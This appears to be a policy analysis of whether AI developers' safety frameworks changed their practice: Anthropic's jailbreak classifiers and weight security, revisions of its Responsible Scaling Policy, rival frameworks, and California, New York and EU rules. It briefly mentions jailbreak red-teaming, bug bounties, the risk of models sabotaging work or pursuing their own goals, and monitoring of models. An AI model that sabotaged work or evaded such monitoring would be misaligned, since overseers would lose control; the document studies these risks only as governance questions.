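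On misuse, he firmly believed that Anthropic would not have become as resistant to jailbreaks without "something very much like the RSP". In his view, researchers had made the classifiers a priority largely because of pressure from the policy. He put as much weight on the policy's role in coordinating staff. Engineers had to build the classifiers into live systems and keep those systems fast, while other staff had to handle complaints from blocked customers, decide on exemption requests and make sure that partners selling Claude ran the same filters. These people had different managers and different views of the danger, but a public goal, which a senior officer followed across departments, kept them working on the same thing.

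He was much less satisfied with the security work. He credited the policy with a concerted effort and faster growth in the company's security capacity, but the effort focused on a few measures, especially the limits on outgoing data. He considered these measures a reasonable bet but worried that they had drawn attention away from duller improvements that would protect the company against many kinds of attack.

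Staff had also disagreed about what ASL-3 security required. Some thought it meant that even a technically skilled employee with authorised access could not steal the weights, which Karnofsky considered unrealistic in the time available. Others did not expect it to stop sophisticated insiders, and he thought Anthropic probably met that lower standard even without the limits on outgoing data. This does not directly show what security Anthropic would have had without the policy, since the company may have added some of its other controls because of the policy. But if Anthropic could comply without its most distinctive measure, the lower standard was probably not very demanding.

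Karnofsky saw the decisions of 2025 at close range, but an assessor has two reasons to treat his account with caution. He was not on the staff when the classifier research began, and his account supports a policy revision he was defending. The new policy replaced many firm requirements with public goals that the company could miss without pausing. He argued that such goals would still push people to act, and the jailbreak work gave him an example of useful pressure. The security work gave him an example of a requirement that pulled effort in a doubtful direction.

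Some of what he wrote was awkward for him, which makes the rest more credible. He accepted responsibility for having stressed the security of model weights too much, and he was unsure whether the jailbreak work had been worth the energy. His account of the classifiers also agrees with the footnote written a year earlier and with the cost figures, neither of which depends on his memory. Anthropic wrote on the same day that the policy had led it to develop stronger safeguards at reasonable cost, but that adds little support, because it came from the same company making the same argument.

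His phrase "something very much like" the policy could also describe an internal target announced by the chief executive and backed by an officer with authority. In his view, most of the pressure came from everyone knowing that the goal was public and that leadership supported it. If so, the threat to halt a launch mattered less than critics and supporters of the first policy assumed. He also reported that work towards ASL-4 under the same policy had less urgency, because its goals seemed abstract and out of reach.

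### Safeguards at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI

In July 2025, two months after Anthropic faced a similar decision, OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which can operate a computer for a user. OpenAI treated it as High in biology and chemistry, though it conceded in the system card that it had no definitive evidence that the system could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. Its safeguards included a fast classifier that picks out conversations about biology and a slower reasoning model that then checks them for danger. OpenAI also trained the model to handle questions whose answers have both peaceful and harmful uses.

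OpenAI's High designation fits the explanation that the framework prompted the safeguards, since OpenAI used the framework's own category and applied safeguards before it was sure they were needed. The timing is harder to interpret, because OpenAI had already put a monitor for biological and chemical risk on its o3 and o4-mini models in April 2025, before it treated any model as High. It could have been preparing for a threshold it saw coming, much as Anthropic started early on classifiers, or simply extending the misuse monitoring it had done since GPT-4. OpenAI may also have been following Anthropic, its main competitor, which by July had published its method and put it into use. Without cost figures like Anthropic's or an insider's account, the available evidence is not enough to tell which explanation is right.

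In February 2026, OpenAI treated its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex as High in cybersecurity, again as a precaution. It added automated monitoring and a programme that gave vetted security professionals fuller access. These safeguards plausibly cost OpenAI some business, because legitimate security testers are natural customers for a coding model and much of their work looks like an attack. But OpenAI also had a strong interest in not selling a tool that criminals used against its other customers, and California's law on frontier AI had already taken effect. Its later decisions about its Astra model are even harder to trace to its framework, because they came after the break-in at Hugging Face.

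Google DeepMind designs its tests to raise an alert before a model reaches a critical capability level. In 2025 it reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had set off the alert for help with cyberattacks but had not reached the critical level. It responded with a plan to test more often and speed up work on safeguards. In August of that year it reported that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, a version built to reason for longer, had set off the alert for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and the company described precautionary safeguards.

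These alerts exist only because of the framework, so the extra testing is easy to trace to it. The safeguards are harder to trace because Google DeepMind already filtered misuse and had many other reasons to improve its filters. Its public documents don't give start dates or cost estimates for work on particular protections. A plan made after an alert is consistent with the framework having prompted it, but a company with a good security team would also make plans after a worrying test.

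xAI is useful as a comparison because its framework came late. It published a draft in February 2025, and in July researchers at rival companies publicly criticised it over Grok 4's missing model card. In August it published both a finished framework and the card, which described filters against requests about biological and chemical weapons. The framework, the criticism and the example of its rivals had all arrived within a few months, and any of them could explain the filters.

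Whatever its reasons, xAI was blocking some requests about biological weapons by late summer 2025 under a much weaker framework than Anthropic's, so Anthropic would very probably have been doing so even without its policy. Anthropic noted that some other companies had adopted biological weapons classifiers similar to its own, and counted this as a success of its policy. If that is right, comparing Anthropic with its rivals would understate the policy's effect, because part of that effect was on the rivals. If the rivals acted for their own reasons, the comparison shows how much Anthropic would have done anyway. The presence of a filter is therefore poor evidence in either direction. How well the filter withstands attack, and how much the developer was willing to give up for that, are more informative.

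### Which safeguards pass

The table lists a verdict on whether the framework brought about each safeguard. "Passes" means most of the expected steps are present and other explanations fit them poorly. "Fails" means the safeguard would probably have been added anyway.

| Safeguard | When | Verdict | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's jailbreak-resistant classifiers | May 2025 | Passes | Costly, limited to models near the threshold, credited to the policy in advance |
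| Anthropic's limits on outgoing data | May 2025 | Passes, on thinner evidence | Unusual elsewhere, and an insider credits the policy |
| A basic filter for biological weapons at Anthropic | In use by July 2023, on Anthropic's account | Fails | Predates the policy, and rivals added filters too |
| Two-person approval for access to weights | In place by May 2025 | Fails | Discussed before the policy, common elsewhere |
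| Anthropic's software and code controls | May 2025 | Cannot be settled | Standard practice, but perhaps introduced sooner because of the policy |
| OpenAI's biological monitors | April to July 2025 | Cannot be settled | Some came before the High designation |
| OpenAI's cybersecurity monitoring and vetted access | February 2026 | Cannot be settled | Followed the designation, but commercial and legal reasons also fit |
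| Google DeepMind's more frequent testing | 2025 | Passes | Direct response to an alert the framework created |
| Google DeepMind's added safeguards | 2025 | Cannot be settled | No public start dates or costs |
| xAI's biological and chemical filters | August 2025 | Cannot be settled | Arrived with the framework, after public criticism |

The conclusion about the classifiers is the firmest. It holds even if one heavily discounts Karnofsky's account, because it also rests on the classifiers' cost and the contrast with Sonnet 4. The conclusion about the limits on outgoing data relies on him much more. He thought the limits went beyond what the modest standard needed, so the policy appears to have caused a measure that its text, read modestly, did not strictly require.

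Several of the unsettled rows depend on whether a safeguard was added sooner than it would have been otherwise. If a deadline led a company to restrict the software on its laptops in 2025 instead of 2027, the company gained two years of protection, but an outsider looking in 2028 would see no difference. Dated project records showing who approved the work and why would settle most of these cases. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind presumably have such records, and an outside auditor could check them without publishing anything that would help a thief.

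## Checking whether the text or the practice gave way

When a framework demands more than a developer is doing, the developer can improve its practice, as Anthropic did with its jailbreak-resistant classifiers, or amend the framework. It can also break the rule, or decide that its model hasn't reached the threshold at which the rule applies. Someone who reads only the current version of a framework will find few breaches, because an amendment removes the rule that the developer would have broken.

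The check therefore needs the date the developer changed each requirement and the date the requirement fell due. A change made years before the due date may reflect a better understanding of the risk, while one made days before more likely reflects what the developer could manage. Timing isn't proof, though, because a company looks hardest at a rule just before applying it and may find real mistakes then. It helps to ask whether the stated reason would have been just as good a year earlier, and whether the company tightened anything in the same revision.

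### Anthropic's lapses and the rewrite of October 2024

Thirteen months after adopting its policy, Anthropic replaced it with version 2.0 and admitted four ways it had not met the literal requirements of the first version.

| Lapse | Anthropic's remedy | What moved |
|---|---|---|
| The latest tests finished three days after the three-month deadline | Extended the interval to six months | Text |
| Staff replaced the sample autonomy tasks without amending the policy | Removed the ambiguity about whether an amendment was necessary | Text |
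| Some tests lacked basic ways of drawing out ability, such as taking the best of several attempts | Began tracking such gaps | Practice |
| Tests in one area were not designed around the sixfold safety margin | Replaced the fixed margin with informal estimates | Text |

Anthropic judged that all four lapses posed minimal risk, and finishing tests three days late is minor. But in three of the four cases, Anthropic changed the rule to fit what its staff had done. It explained that the three-month interval had led teams to test often when they should have been improving the tests. That is a sensible reason, but the change also halved the minimum frequency of testing, one of the few duties in the first policy that clearly went beyond earlier practice.

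Version 2.0 also changed what would trigger stronger safeguards. Under the first policy, a model that passed half of the sample autonomy tasks needed ASL-3 protection. Under version 2.0, the same result led only to further tests and faster preparation, because Anthropic no longer thought those abilities justified ASL-3. This removed the only numerical trigger for ASL-3. Anthropic added a threshold for models that could significantly speed up AI research. It also dropped a rule, already in force, that ASL-2 security should protect against distillation, which means training another model on Claude's answers.

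Another change in version 2.0 made the framework stricter by requiring Anthropic to make a positive case that a model was far enough below a threshold, where previously it had relied on tests specified in advance. Seven months later, because of that burden of proof, an ambiguous result for Claude Opus 4 led to stronger safeguards. This change probably did more to raise Anthropic's practice than the rules dropped in version 2.0 would have done, even though the new version looks like a loosening when its changes are counted one by one.

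### Two amendments shortly before ASL-3 applied

Anthropic activated ASL-3 on 22 May 2025, after amending the policy twice in the previous eight weeks.

The first amendment, version 2.1, took effect on 31 March. In it, Anthropic withdrew its original promise to define ASL-4 and its tests before training an ASL-3 model, arguing that dangerous abilities do not arrive in neat levels. It promised instead to reconsider all its thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards. Anthropic did part of the work the old promise required by adding a threshold for models that could substantially help a moderately resourced state develop weapons and splitting the AI research threshold in two. But it still had not defined most of the ASL-4 safeguards when it rewrote the policy in 2026. Under the original promise, anyone could have asked for the missing definition when Anthropic activated ASL-3.

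The second amendment, version 2.2, took effect on 14 May, eight days before activation. It changed a footnote listing the attackers that ASL-3 security did not have to stop. The old footnote excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". The new one excluded sophisticated insiders and state-compromised insiders as two separate groups. The standard therefore stopped covering skilled engineers who stole the weights on their own, and employees who worked for a foreign government but were not highly sophisticated.

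Anthropic called this a minor revision. It argued that the main biological danger was many people getting access to a model without safeguards, and that a universal jailbreak was more likely to cause this than theft of the weights. It added that few employees could steal the weights anyway. For the AI research threshold, it said the danger was sabotage by the model itself.

These reasons are respectable, but none depended on anything learned in May 2025. Seven months earlier, in version 2.0, Anthropic had already clarified which attackers ASL-3 covered and had kept most insiders among them. Karnofsky also thought it unrealistic to stop skilled insiders by then. The most natural explanation is that the deadline made clear Anthropic was not going to meet the requirement, so the company removed it. Under ASL-3 as a whole, then, Anthropic improved its practice to meet the misuse rules but weakened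 part of the security standard.

### What version 3.0 replaced

By February 2026 Anthropic was close to triggering its next requirement. Once a model could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at the company, Anthropic had to show that it had identified and reduced the risks of the model pursuing its own goals. On 10 February it decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached that threshold, but said that ruling this out was becoming "increasingly difficult" and depended on more subjective judgements than it would like. Two weeks later, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) dropped both the threshold and the requirement.

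In this case, Anthropic's practice continued after the text of its policy was weakened. On the day it announced its decision about Opus 4.6, it also published a report on the model's sabotage risk, as it had promised when it launched Opus 4.5. Six months later, although the policy no longer required Anthropic to show that the risk was acceptable, the Anthropic Risk Report of August 2026 still argued at length, in a chain of eight main claims, that catastrophe from misaligned models was unlikely.

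The larger change was to the promise to pause. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) opened by describing the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" potentially catastrophic models without adequate safeguards. Version 3.0 removed that language. Anthropic explained that it worried, as METR had in 2023, that careful companies would slow down while reckless ones did not. It also said that if it stopped, it would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier.

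Anthropic therefore separated its own plans from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The table summarises the two lists in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026).

| Threshold | Anthropic's own plan | Recommendation for the industry |
|---|---|---|
| A model significantly helps people with basic training make chemical or biological weapons | Keep ASL-3 protections or better | A strong argument that individuals and small teams are not much likelier to cause a catastrophe |
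| A model replaces the rare experts needed to invent new weapons of this kind | Apply ASL-3 protections to more kinds of use | The same argument for well-funded groups, probably with security that resists states |
| A model trusted with sensitive work could carry out sabotage | Report on its abilities, the monitoring and the risk | A strong argument that it will not do so with catastrophic results |
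| Models automate or dramatically accelerate AI research | Complete specific research, monitoring and testing projects, and report on them | Protection against the most capable states and against the company's own staff, including its chief executive |

The right-hand column of the second and fourth rows contains much of what people had expected ASL-4 to require. Williams and Freund described the change as a shift in the starting point in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI. Anthropic used to start from a high level of protection, which it could lower if rivals did less. Now it starts from a lower level and raises it if rivals do more or if it has a clear lead. In an appendix, Anthropic promises to delay development if it has, or will soon have, a model at the last threshold and it has clear evidence that no competitor is close. The promise will seldom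 apply, because Anthropic would need good information about work that its rivals keep private.

Anthropic introduced two new kinds of document to make up for some of what it dropped. The Frontier Safety Roadmap lists dated goals for security, alignment (keeping a model's behaviour in line with its developer's intentions), safeguards and policy. Anthropic describes these as public goals rather than "hard commitments", and it grades its own progress. It has promised to try not to lower a goal simply because it can't reach it. One goal was to keep central records of all its critical development work and use AI to search them for security threats and suspicious behaviour by staff or models.

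Anthropic publishes Risk Reports every three to six months. They cover every publicly released model and any internal models that Anthropic thinks pose significantly greater risks than those in earlier reports. Anthropic must estimate the risk that remains after safeguards and explain why it thinks the benefits justify that risk. If it relies heavily on the argument that rivals would create much of the risk anyway, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report.

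According to Williams and Freund, no other frontier company explained its decisions about internal models in such a structured way, so this part of version 3.0 went beyond common practice even as the rest retreated. But an outside review is required only if a model has crossed the AI research threshold and Anthropic has cut important information from the public report. Anthropic makes both judgements, and Williams and Freund concluded that for now the company would be "grading its own homework".

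### Four more versions by July

Anthropic has amended version 3.0 often, strengthening some commitments and weakening others. In April it gave the Trust the power to demand an outside review and to approve the reviewers. In May it revised the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons. In July it promised to disclose every redaction in the public reports, but it also began promising the complete version to at least 200 employees rather than giving it to all staff with regular clearance. That matters because the policy relies on employees to object if the public version misleads readers.

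The threshold for automated AI research deserves the closest attention because it determines when an outside review may become compulsory and when the promise to delay applies. In February's version 3.0, a model crossed the threshold if it could compress two years of past AI progress into one. In April Anthropic specified that overall AI progress would have to double in speed and that doubling researchers' productivity would not be enough. In July it added that the threshold would remain uncrossed if progress were steady or slowing, even if AI tools were making progress dramatically faster than it would otherwise have been. Anthropic called the April change mostly a clarification, but both changes make the threshold harder to cross than it was under a broad reading of the February wording.

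According to Playtech's *Anthropic a declanșat alarma privind inteligența artificială capabilă să se îmbunătățească singură* (2026), a Romanian report that relays Gizmodo, Anthropic warned in its stock market filing of 2 November 2026 that it might be approaching the threshold. The version of 10 November treated the threshold as already met.

### What OpenAI and Google DeepMind changed

OpenAI revised its framework in April 2025, three months before it first treated a product, ChatGPT agent, as High in biology and chemistry. The revision loosened several commitments. OpenAI dropped its promise to test whenever effective compute more than doubled. It also stopped tracking persuasion as a risk under the framework and left it to its usage rules, although it had already rated some released models medium in that category. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at the company, pointed out that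 OpenAI also no longer promised to test fine-tuned versions of a model unless it planned to release the weights, a change missing from its summary of the revision. The earlier promise to test fine-tuned versions had been the clearest advance on its handling of GPT-4.

Other parts became stricter or at least more explicit. OpenAI now required a written report on safeguards for its advisory group to review, and it added requirements for large-scale internal use. It is harder to tell whether the release rule became stricter. The first framework barred release of any model that still scored high after safeguards, while the second allows release of a model with High capability if the safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk. The two rules could produce the same decision about the same model, but staff now judge the safeguards directly, without having to produce a lower score. The revision came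 too close to the first High designation for an outsider to be confident that OpenAI wrote it without the designated product in mind, but it did not exempt OpenAI from adding safeguards. OpenAI said in August 2026 that it would rewrite the framework again.

Google DeepMind's first framework contained almost no firm commitments, so there was little to loosen. The second version, of February 2025, recommended security levels for its thresholds, where the first had only listed the levels as options. It also described some safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry and said that Google DeepMind's own adoption of them might depend on whether others did the same. Anthropic made a similar distinction a year later and was criticized far more, probably because Google DeepMind, unlike Anthropic, had never promised to pause. The third version, of September 2025, extended safety reviews to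 some large internal uses and added a threshold for harmful manipulation, five months after OpenAI had stopped tracking persuasion. Google DeepMind published it a month after a Gemini model had triggered the company's alert for chemical and biological weapons. The main changes across these versions were additions, but most of the provisions remained recommendations, which are easier to add than firm commitments.

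### Whether loosening a commitment breaks it

Critics of version 3.0 say that companies keep their commitments only until doing so becomes burdensome. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post in his AI newsletter, Zvi Mowshowitz argued that Anthropic had broken promises that people had relied on when deciding whether to work for the company or support it. He collected similar complaints from others. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, recalled Anthropic employees telling him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime critic of AI developers, could remember only one partial exception to the rule that AI companies abandon safety promises "as soon as the bill comes due".

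Mowshowitz thanked Anthropic for admitting the change early, which he thought better than amending the policy just before a release. He did not ask the company to pause merely because it had once said it would, but he thought it should accept the consequences of having given its word and stop calling its plans commitments.

On a literal reading, Anthropic did not break its policy, because it had always reserved the right to revise it and the old version let it lower its safeguards if a rival went ahead without equivalent ones. But it benefited from the impression that its commitments were firmer than that. Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee whom Mowshowitz quotes, conceded that much of the original text, and many statements by staff in 2023 and 2024, had made the commitments sound far more "ironclad" than they turned out to be. He called this poor judgement and included himself in the criticism.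 He also wrote that staff had been discussing something like version 3.0 since January 2025. If so, for more than a year Anthropic's published policy contained requirements that people inside the company were already working to replace, and it would have misled a reader who took it as a guide to planned practice.

Karnofsky defended the change on different grounds. He thought a unilateral pause would usually do little good, because rivals would carry on and the evidence of danger would be too ambiguous to persuade governments. He also thought the unreachable requirements were already doing harm. Crossing one of the higher thresholds would have forced Anthropic to stop or slow down, so he felt enormous pressure to find that its models had not crossed it. He did not think the company had made unreasonable calls, but he wanted to remove the temptation. In his view, an ambitious but achievable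 target changes behaviour more, much as a runner does better chasing a personal best than a world record.

Williams and Freund began closer to the critics' view and ended closer to Karnofsky's. They worried that dropping the pause made Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, and that other companies would copy the weaker promises but not the new reports. But they had never expected Anthropic to pause, and they preferred an honest account of its limits to a promise it would not keep. They also thought Anthropic could have promised more on its own, such as a minimum level of staff or money for the Roadmap.

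The events of November 2026 gave each side some support. The threshold Anthropic declared crossed is close to the one that would have required ASL-4 security under version 2.2. Karnofsky had written that Anthropic could meet such a standard in time only by pausing, possibly for years, or by restricting its models almost as severely. So Anthropic removed its most burdensome requirement less than nine months before it would have come due, as the critics would predict. But Anthropic also declared the threshold crossed in a document for investors, which fits Karnofsky's theory that such admissions become easier once they no longer force a halt.

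On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in an essay that the company had postponed the first stage of training its next model from November to January. Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January, moves 100 staff to safety*, reported that the delay was at least six weeks and that the company was also moving more than 100 additional employees to safety work. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the decision and that Anthropic had raised its own standards for training. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, described the same essay as announcing a pause in the general release of new advanced models, which is a different and potentially larger step.

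Mowshowitz had promised to admit publicly that he was wrong if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period at an important sacrifice. Amodei argued that six weeks was substantial because leading American AI companies are often only a few months apart, but it is far shorter than the pause Karnofsky thought the old text might have required. The delay counts against the prediction that Anthropic would give up nothing without a binding rule, but it doesn't show whether the company would make the much larger sacrifice that it dropped from the policy in February.

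### Whether achievable targets ask for less

A goal that staff already think they can reach may be one the company would have reached anyway. Let *c* be the most protection a developer *could* achieve with a serious effort, and *b*, as before, the protection it *would* have achieved without the commitment. A target *r* is achievable if it is no higher than *c*, and it has depth if it is higher than *b*. If *c* is well above *b*, a target can meet both conditions.

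Suppose that *b* is 40 and *c* is 60 on an invented scale of 100, and that a model is certain to reach the threshold.

| Target | Level required (*r*) | Chance it still stands when due | Expected depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Far out of reach | 90 | 5% | 2.5 |
| Ambitious but achievable | 55 | 80% | 12 |
| Barely above existing plans | 42 | 80% | 1.6 |

Karnofsky argues that Anthropic moved from the first row to the second. Critics suspect that it moved to the third, which would be no improvement. Who is right depends on the actual goals.

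The goals that Anthropic has met look closer to the third row. By 2 April 2026, just over five weeks after version 3.0 took effect, it had met two of them by launching ambitious research projects in security and writing an internal report on how changes to its data retention policies could improve its safeguards. Work completed that quickly was probably under way or planned when Anthropic set the goals. Developing an internal method for finding jailbreaks was harder. Anthropic met that goal by building an automated system and comparing it with the bug bounties it ran from 20 April to 11 September. That goal probably had more depth than the other two, though outsiders can't tell how much more.

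Finishing an easy goal can still be useful if a harder one follows. After Anthropic launched the security projects, it replaced the goal of launching them with more detailed goals for the projects themselves. If later goals require work that staff would not otherwise have chosen, the Roadmap could gain depth over time. The record is still too short to tell whether that is happening.

Karnofsky's own best example also presents a difficulty. He credits the old policy with Anthropic's resistance to jailbreaks, and he describes that target as ambitious but achievable. But Anthropic chose the target in 2023 based on what it thought would keep the risk low, before staff had confirmed that they could reach it. The target proved achievable only later, and meeting it took a lot of computing power. A Roadmap drawn up in 2023 by asking each team what it could manage might well have set a lower standard.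 Setting targets based on risk doesn't guarantee that they will be useful, since it also produced the ASL-4 demands that Anthropic later abandoned. But it did produce the jailbreak safeguards, the case with the best evidence that a framework changed what a developer did. None of the Roadmap goals completed so far has comparable evidence.

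## When laws require frameworks

In February 2026, Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause, which was part of a policy that no law had required it to write. By then, however, a California law required the largest developers to publish some kind of framework and follow it. New York has passed a similar law, and developers that sign the European Union's code of practice commit to adopting a framework.

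A law like this can codify what leading companies already do and still require something new from the rest. In the notation used for treaties, the law sets the same required level *r* for every company, while each company has its own *b*, the level it would have reached without the law. The law has no depth for a company whose *b* is at least *r*, and considerable depth for one whose *b* is far below *r*. An assessor therefore has to compare *r* and *b* separately for each company and each duty, because a company may be ahead on testing and behind on reporting.

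### What California, New York and the EU require

California enacted SB 53 on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. According to the text in *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in AGORA, a database of AI laws, its main duties apply to developers that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Each must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework describing how it approaches ten topics, including capability thresholds, safeguards, outside testing, the security of unreleased weights and the risks of using its own models internally. A developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

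Developers also have duties outside the framework. With each new model, they must publish a summary of their risk assessments. They must report serious safety incidents to the state within 15 days. They must also send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. Staff who work on these risks must have a way to raise concerns anonymously inside the company.

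New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed on 19 December 2025, follows the same plan. Andrews, in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*, reported that the final text required less of developers than the version legislators had passed, after pressure from the technology industry. An amendment signed in March 2026, New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, replaced that text, and the act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The amended act is slightly stricter than California's law. The framework must describe "in detail" how the company handles the ten topics, the company must report incidents within 72 hours, and a state office must approve any schedule other than quarterly for the summaries on internal use. Pozza, Scott and White (2026), in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, add that the office can make rules, so New York could tighten some requirements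 later.

The EU's AI Act instead places duties on companies whose models pose "systemic risk", meaning the most advanced models. The Code of Practice of July 2025 gives these companies a voluntary way to show that they comply. The European Commission lists Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories in *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta declined to sign, citing harm to innovation in Europe, according to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025), but it is still subject to the AI Act.

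| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | In force since 1 January 2026 | Takes effect 1 January 2027 | Published 10 July 2025, with Commission enforcement of the AI Act's duties from 2 August 2026 |
| Who must have a framework | Developers above the computing and revenue thresholds | The same, for models developed, deployed or operating in New York | Signatories whose models pose systemic risk |
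| Standard for the framework | Describe the company's approach to ten topics | Describe in detail how the company handles them | "State-of-the-art" |
| Enforcement | Fine of up to $1 million | Up to $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | Requests for information, access to models, recalls |

The Commission's dates come from artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, which adds that companies have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance.

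### Following one's own rules

Neither state law requires a particular safeguard, such as filters against biological misuse that withstand a set number of hours of expert attack. Each requires the company to have rules and follow them, but lets the company decide their content. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wrote in *SB 53* (2025) that the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards" and that developers need only explain "whether and how" they assess and manage catastrophic risks. On that reading, a company could address outside testing by explaining that it seldom uses outside testers.

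The duty to comply still has some effect. In 2024 Anthropic admitted that its staff had replaced the sample autonomy tasks in its policy without amending the text. Under SB 53, a company could be fined for a similar lapse in following its legally required framework. OpenAI would have had to publicly justify dropping its promise to test fine-tuned versions of its models if the promise had been in a framework covered by the law at the time and the change had counted as material.

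Under these laws, a company that finds a rule burdensome can no longer safely ignore it, but it can amend the rule and publish its reasons. In the formula for expected depth, *p* × *s* × (*r* − *b*), the laws therefore do little to raise *s*, the chance that a rule still stands when a model reaches the threshold. They may also lower *r*, because lawyers who know that the state can fine a company for missing its own targets will probably advise it to set modest ones.

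Earlier drafts of SB 53 went further. According to the committee's list of cuts, legislators removed annual independent audits from 2030, which would have checked whether companies followed their own protocols, and a maximum fine of $10 million. They also took the risk assessments for internal models out of the public reports. The state now receives summaries in confidence, and they are exempt from public records requests. The law therefore produces new evidence about what companies do with unreleased models, but the public can't use it to judge frameworks.

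### The same law at different companies

Legislators in both states acknowledged that they were codifying existing practice. They wrote into the laws that the major developers had "already voluntarily established" frameworks as best practice, but that not all of them reported enough. In *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law*, the law firm Morrison Foerster advises companies to check whether they can use their current frameworks to comply, which suggests that the act does not require much that is new.

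The table applies the comparison to five developers. It assumes that they meet the thresholds for size and computing power, which some may not.

| Developer | Before the rules applied | What the rules add |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Framework since 2023, system cards with new models | Reports to the state on incidents and internal use, and fines |
| OpenAI | Framework since 2023, system cards | The same |
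| xAI | Finished framework in August 2025, after releasing Grok 4 without a model card | A penalty if it repeats that lapse |
| Meta | Published framework | The same state duties as Anthropic, and compliance with the EU's AI Act without the Code |
| Mistral AI | No framework on METR's list | A framework under the Code, if it has a model with systemic risk |

SB 53 requires something new even of the leading developers, because no company sent California quarterly summaries before the state set up a way to receive them. The law also defines catastrophe broadly. It covers an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage, while Alaga and colleagues set their threshold at 10,000 deaths or $100 billion. A company that wrote its framework for the larger disasters may have to widen it.

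The laws have the least effect on developers below their thresholds. SB 53 originally covered companies with $100 million in revenue, but legislators raised the figure to $500 million. A small developer with a dangerous model and no framework can therefore be exempt from writing one, even though the requirement would have changed such companies' practices the most.

### Precedents and the state of the art

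Developers often object that a proposed rule is unworkable, and a natural response is to show that some company already follows it. Stelling and colleagues looked for such evidence in *Existing Industry Practice for the EU AI Act's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice Safety and Security Measures* (2025). They searched the frameworks, model cards and other public documents of more than a dozen companies for passages relevant to each measure in the safety and security section of the Code's third draft, which contained 16 commitments. For most measures, they found relevant quotations from at least five companies. They cautioned that a quotation doesn't indicate legal compliance, and the final Code differs from the draft they used.

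The Code could require companies to do more than they already do, even if every measure has a precedent. Suppose exactly five of twelve companies follow each of 40 measures. The average company then follows fewer than 17 of them (40 × 5 ÷ 12), and possibly no company follows all 40. Quotations are also evidence of what a company wrote, which may differ from what it does. The study is good evidence that most of the draft's measures were feasible. To learn what the Code would change at, say, Amazon, an assessor would have to note which measures have no Amazon quotation, then check the rest against what Amazon did.

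The Code's wording sets the requirement above common practice. Signatories commit to a "state-of-the-art" framework (Commitment 1, excerpted in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*). They also recognise, in the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), that appropriate measures will often require "at least the state of the art", unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule out the systemic risk. For example, if the median company tests its filters for a day and the best tests them for a month, common practice is a day, but the state of the art is closer to a month.

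SaferAI scored Anthropic's framework highest, but still well below what a company would score by adopting every leading practice found among its peers. If regulators took "state of the art" to mean the best practice on each point, even Anthropic would fall well short. The Commission does not have to interpret its phrase that way, so the scores only roughly illustrate how demanding the wording could become.

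A standard of this kind also changes as safeguards improve. Anthropic made its jailbreak-resistant classifiers far cheaper to run within a year and published the method. Rivals would now find it harder to argue that strong filters are beyond the state of the art or too expensive. A safeguard that one company adopted because of its voluntary framework could thus become something a regulator expects from every company. But the word "often" leaves companies room to argue, and much depends on how firmly the Commission uses its powers. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, described the safety chapter as a "minimum standard of practice" that might shape expectations elsewhere.

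### The frameworks companies wrote for regulators

Anthropic (2025) endorsed SB 53 three weeks before it became law, writing that its requirements "would formalize practices that Anthropic and many other frontier AI companies already follow". On Anthropic's own account, the law would at first require little that Anthropic wasn't already doing. It argued that without the law, companies with more powerful models might be tempted to "dial back" their safety and disclosure programmes to compete. It also wanted the bill to go further, for example by requiring more detail about tests and safeguards and letting regulators update the rules.

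Anthropic then wrote a separate document, its Frontier Compliance Framework, to satisfy SB 53. It said its Responsible Scaling Policy would remain voluntary and could go beyond the law or differ from it. Anthropic rewrote that policy two months after SB 53 took effect, but the policy was not the document it had designated for compliance.

OpenAI did the same on 28 May 2026 with its *Frontier Governance Framework*. By its own terms, the document is OpenAI's framework under SB 53 and the public summary of the one it needs under the EU Code. OpenAI designed it to meet "baseline legal requirements", but in its announcement described its Preparedness Framework as including "internal practices that go beyond current legal requirements".

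Comparing OpenAI's two documents shows which promises it was willing to put under the law. Many of the thresholds match; for example, the middle tier for biological and chemical weapons closely follows High in the Preparedness Framework. Both documents bar the release of a model until safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk. But the legal document has no equivalent of OpenAI's most burdensome promise, the voluntary Preparedness Framework's rule on halting *development* at Critical.

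OpenAI's legal document, the Frontier Governance Framework, covers harmful manipulation, which the EU Code lists among its systemic risks. The Preparedness Framework has no equivalent, because OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion under it in April 2025. OpenAI seems to have returned to the subject because of the law, although it calls its approach exploratory, sets no tiers for manipulation, and prefers monitoring after release to testing beforehand.

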